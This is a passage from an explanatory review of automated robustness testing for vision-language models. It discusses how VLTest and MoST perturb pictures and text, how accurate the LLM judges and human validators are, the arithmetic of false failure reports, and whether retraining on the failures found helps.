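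The program VLTest divides a photograph into a 32-by-32 grid and describes each cell with one of 8,192 codes. It swaps the 15 most frequent codes for others and turns the grid back into a picture, which may have slightly different colours or textures. Other models reword the text. Filters then discard most changes that would alter the right answer.

The target gets four versions of each test: the original picture and text, a changed picture, a changed text, and both changes together. A test counts as a *joint failure* only if the target is right on the first three versions and wrong on the fourth. One example changed the shading of some donuts in the picture and reworded "What color are the donuts?" as "Which color do these donuts have?" The target answered "brown" to the first three versions and "yellow" to the fourth.

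When altering an input changes a model's answer, the right answer may have changed too. VLTest therefore uses another model, Llama-4-Maverick, as a judge. It first checks whether the old answer is still right for the altered input, without seeing the tested model's reply, and only then whether that reply is wrong. Across six task-specific models, the judge confirmed 81.7% of 148,314 suspected failures. In another 14.8%, the right answer had changed, often because a rewording altered a number or a word like "all".

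Graduate students then labelled a sample of the confirmed failures and agreed with 89% to 95% of them, depending on the task and kind of failure. They also agreed with 85% to 95% of the judge's rejections, so the judge rejected some real failures.

The search is efficient by its own measure. It found one joint failure for every 7.6 joint tests. With changes to only the picture or only the text, it found 1.8 to 2.5 times as many confirmed failures as two older generators with the same number of calls to the target. It also worked on two commercial models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, though with only about 40 starting inputs per task. (Both are well behind the leading models of late 2026.)

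These counts are little guide to how many failure modes there are. The 85,390 joint failures come from 600 combinations of a model and a starting input, an average of 142 for each. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that they count failing inputs rather than distinct faults. When they sorted 180 joint failures by hand, 98 involved matching properties to the right objects or working out how things were arranged.

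Where the models' scores allowed a comparison, the separate effects of the two changes were also enough to predict 83.5% of joint failures. In these cases, each change moved the model towards the wrong answer, and their combined effect produced the failure. The other 16.5% required some further interaction between picture and text.

### Could a person still do the task?

Weissl, Breitembach and Stocco (2026), in *Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models*, asked whether models are more sensitive to damage to the picture or to the text. Their program, MoST, had four open models draw boxes around named objects and used an evolutionary search to look for small changes that made the boxes wrong. It could blur the picture, add fog or remove patches. It could also misspell words in the text, replace them with synonyms or similar-sounding words, such as "ella font" for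 "elephant", or surround the instruction with irrelevant text.

Changing the text usually caused a failure faster than changing the picture. For Qwen3-VL on pictures with several kinds of object, a search that changed only the text took an average of 558 tests and 30 seconds, while one that changed only the picture took 3,003 tests and 194 seconds and succeeded less often. Changing both worked about as well as changing the text alone, and needed smaller text changes in 12 of 16 settings.

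The failure rate depends heavily on what counts as a failure. For the small model Kimi-VL on the same kind of picture, changing both inputs produced clearly wrong boxes in 16% of cases. The figure rises to 92% if it includes replies that the program couldn't read as boxes. Unreadable replies are a problem for software that depends on the output, but they don't show that the model failed to detect the object.

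Weissl and colleagues then gave 144 of the altered cases to people, who made 2,976 assessments. In 60% to 76% of the assessments, depending on the model the search had targeted, people thought they could do the task. In most of the others, they complained that the picture or text was unclear.

People who accepted a case drew much better boxes than the models had. Their average overlap with the correct boxes, on the measure Yan and colleagues also used, was 0.47 to 0.54, compared with 0.01 to 0.24 for the models. People still did better when every refusal counted as zero. But the models had to score at least 0.5 on the original picture to enter the test, so people's scores on the altered pictures only about matched that minimum. People also agreed poorly about which cases were usable, with a kappa of 0.2, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Many of the cases therefore show real failures,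 but a team would have to check each one before adding it to a list.

### Why better targets need better judges

Generators built for ordinary classifiers also produce invalid tests. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, examined five generators on three tasks with the help of 220 people. Automatic validators accepted 84% of the generated inputs, but some of these no longer had the expected label, so a test could pair a recognisable picture with the wrong answer.

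A judge that checks the target's answers makes mistakes of its own. Suppose it is right 90% of the time, both when the target has failed and when the target has answered correctly. If the target fails on a share $r$ of questions, the share of reported failures that are false is

$$\frac{0.1\,(1-r)}{0.1\,(1-r) + 0.9\,r}.$$

The share of reports that are false rises from 21% when the target fails on 30% of questions to 78% when it fails on 3%. As with human validators, this happens because the judge has more correct answers to misjudge, not because it has become worse. The table gives the numbers for 10,000 questions. Its last column assumes that people then check every report, confirm all the real failures, and wrongly confirm 5% of the false reports.

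| Target fails on | Real failures reported | False reports | Share false | Share false after human checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2,700 | 700 | 21% | 1% |
| 3% | 270 | 970 | 78% | 15% |
| 0.3% | 27 | 997 | 97% | 65% |

Human validation therefore becomes more important as the target improves, even though there are fewer real failures to find. People have to check 1.3 reports per real failure in the first row, 4.6 in the second and 38 in the third. Weissl and colleagues paid their assessors about 4 euro cents per assessment. At that price, five assessments per report would cost about 25 cents per real failure in the first row and 7.60 euros in the third. This is affordable, but the last column shows that assessors also have to become more accurate, and they often disagree most on the same unclear pictures that a judge gets wrong.

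Better automatic judging would help. To keep false reports at 21% when the target fails on 3% of questions, the judge could misjudge only 0.7% of correct answers. A system could also require two judges to agree before it reports a failure. If each judge were right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, 29% of the reports would be false and 19% of the real failures would be missed. Real judges share errors, so the gain would be smaller.

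Jain and colleagues had five people per question check Gemini's verdicts on whether questions were valid, and the people agreed with Gemini in 80% of 2,000 judgements. This is limited evidence that Gemini judges validity well, because it called about 83% of the trained questioner's questions valid. If people did too, a judge that called every question valid would agree with them just as often.

People and Gemini agreed on whether the target had failed in 75% of 1,200 judgements. If people were always right and Gemini was equally likely to misjudge a failure and a success, roughly 29% of the failures reported for the 3-billion-parameter target would be false. For Qwen3-VL-8B with the same questioner, 78% of reported failures would be false, and the true failure rate would be about 9% instead of 29%. These figures are probably too pessimistic, because people make mistakes too. Under the same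 assumptions, the trained questioner would still beat the untrained one, and by a wider margin, because false reports make up more of the untrained questioner's score.

VLTest does better partly because its judge has an easier task. People have already answered the original question, so the judge mostly decides whether that answer still holds after a small change. It also judges only cases in which the target's answer is no longer among the accepted ones, and most of these cases are real failures. The disadvantage is that the search stays close to photographs that people have already labelled.

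### Errors that the judge shares

False reports at least reach a person who can reject them, but errors that the target and the judge share reach nobody.

The questioner of Jain and colleagues is particularly vulnerable to this problem. Its verifier during training was Qwen3-VL-30B, which is from the same family as all the targets, so they may well share weaknesses. When the verifier and the target are both wrong, the questioner gets no reward, and training steers it towards other questions. Using Gemini to judge the final results doesn't recover the questions lost this way.

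Duan and colleagues took more care, choosing a judge from a different family than any of the models they tested and an image filter that doesn't share a vision encoder with them. This should reduce shared errors, but different networks still fail on many of the same pictures. Wiles and colleagues collected 12,332 generated pictures that a ResNet-50 got wrong. A second ResNet-50, trained with a different seed, failed on 78% of them, and networks pretrained on a much larger collection failed on 39% to 53%. A judge with that much overlap could miss up to half of the target's failures.

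Generators draw some rare scenes too often and others hardly ever. Only about one crayfish in 10,000 is blue, but nine of 100 pictures that Imagen drew from the plain crayfish prompt contained a blue one. Wiles and colleagues mention a lawnmower falling from the sky, which appears in a real ImageNet photograph but which a generator might almost never draw when asked for a lawnmower. Generators and vision systems both learn from pictures on the web, so the target may fail to recognise a scene that is rare there, and the generator may fail to draw it.

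A team can measure some of this by having people check a random sample of the answers the judge passed as correct. If 300 such answers contain no failure, then by the rule of three the team can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the passed answers are wrong. The check covers only the questions the machine asked, so the team also needs some questions and pictures from people or from real use.

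### Does training on the failures fix them?

Engineers can use machine-made failures as training data, because a generator can supply thousands of examples of a failure mode. Jain and colleagues ask how such failures could improve a model, but they didn't retrain the models they tested. Duan and colleagues suggest rerunning the failures as tests after each change to a system, which would show whether a known error has come back.

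Results from other kinds of search are mixed. Retraining helped AlexNet little on new 3D objects and barely helped the models studied by Li and colleagues. But Gao and colleagues reported that training on failures found with AdaVision fixed those failure modes on new images without lowering accuracy on ordinary ones.

A fair test of machine-found failures would retrain one copy of the target model on the failures and another on the same number of randomly chosen examples. It would then train a new questioner against each copy, because the target may have learned only to handle the kinds of questions the old questioner tends to ask.

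The training examples also need correct answers. In a false report, the target was right and the judge was wrong. If 78% of the reports are false and engineers train on the judge's answers without checking them, most of the examples will teach the target to replace a right answer with a wrong one.
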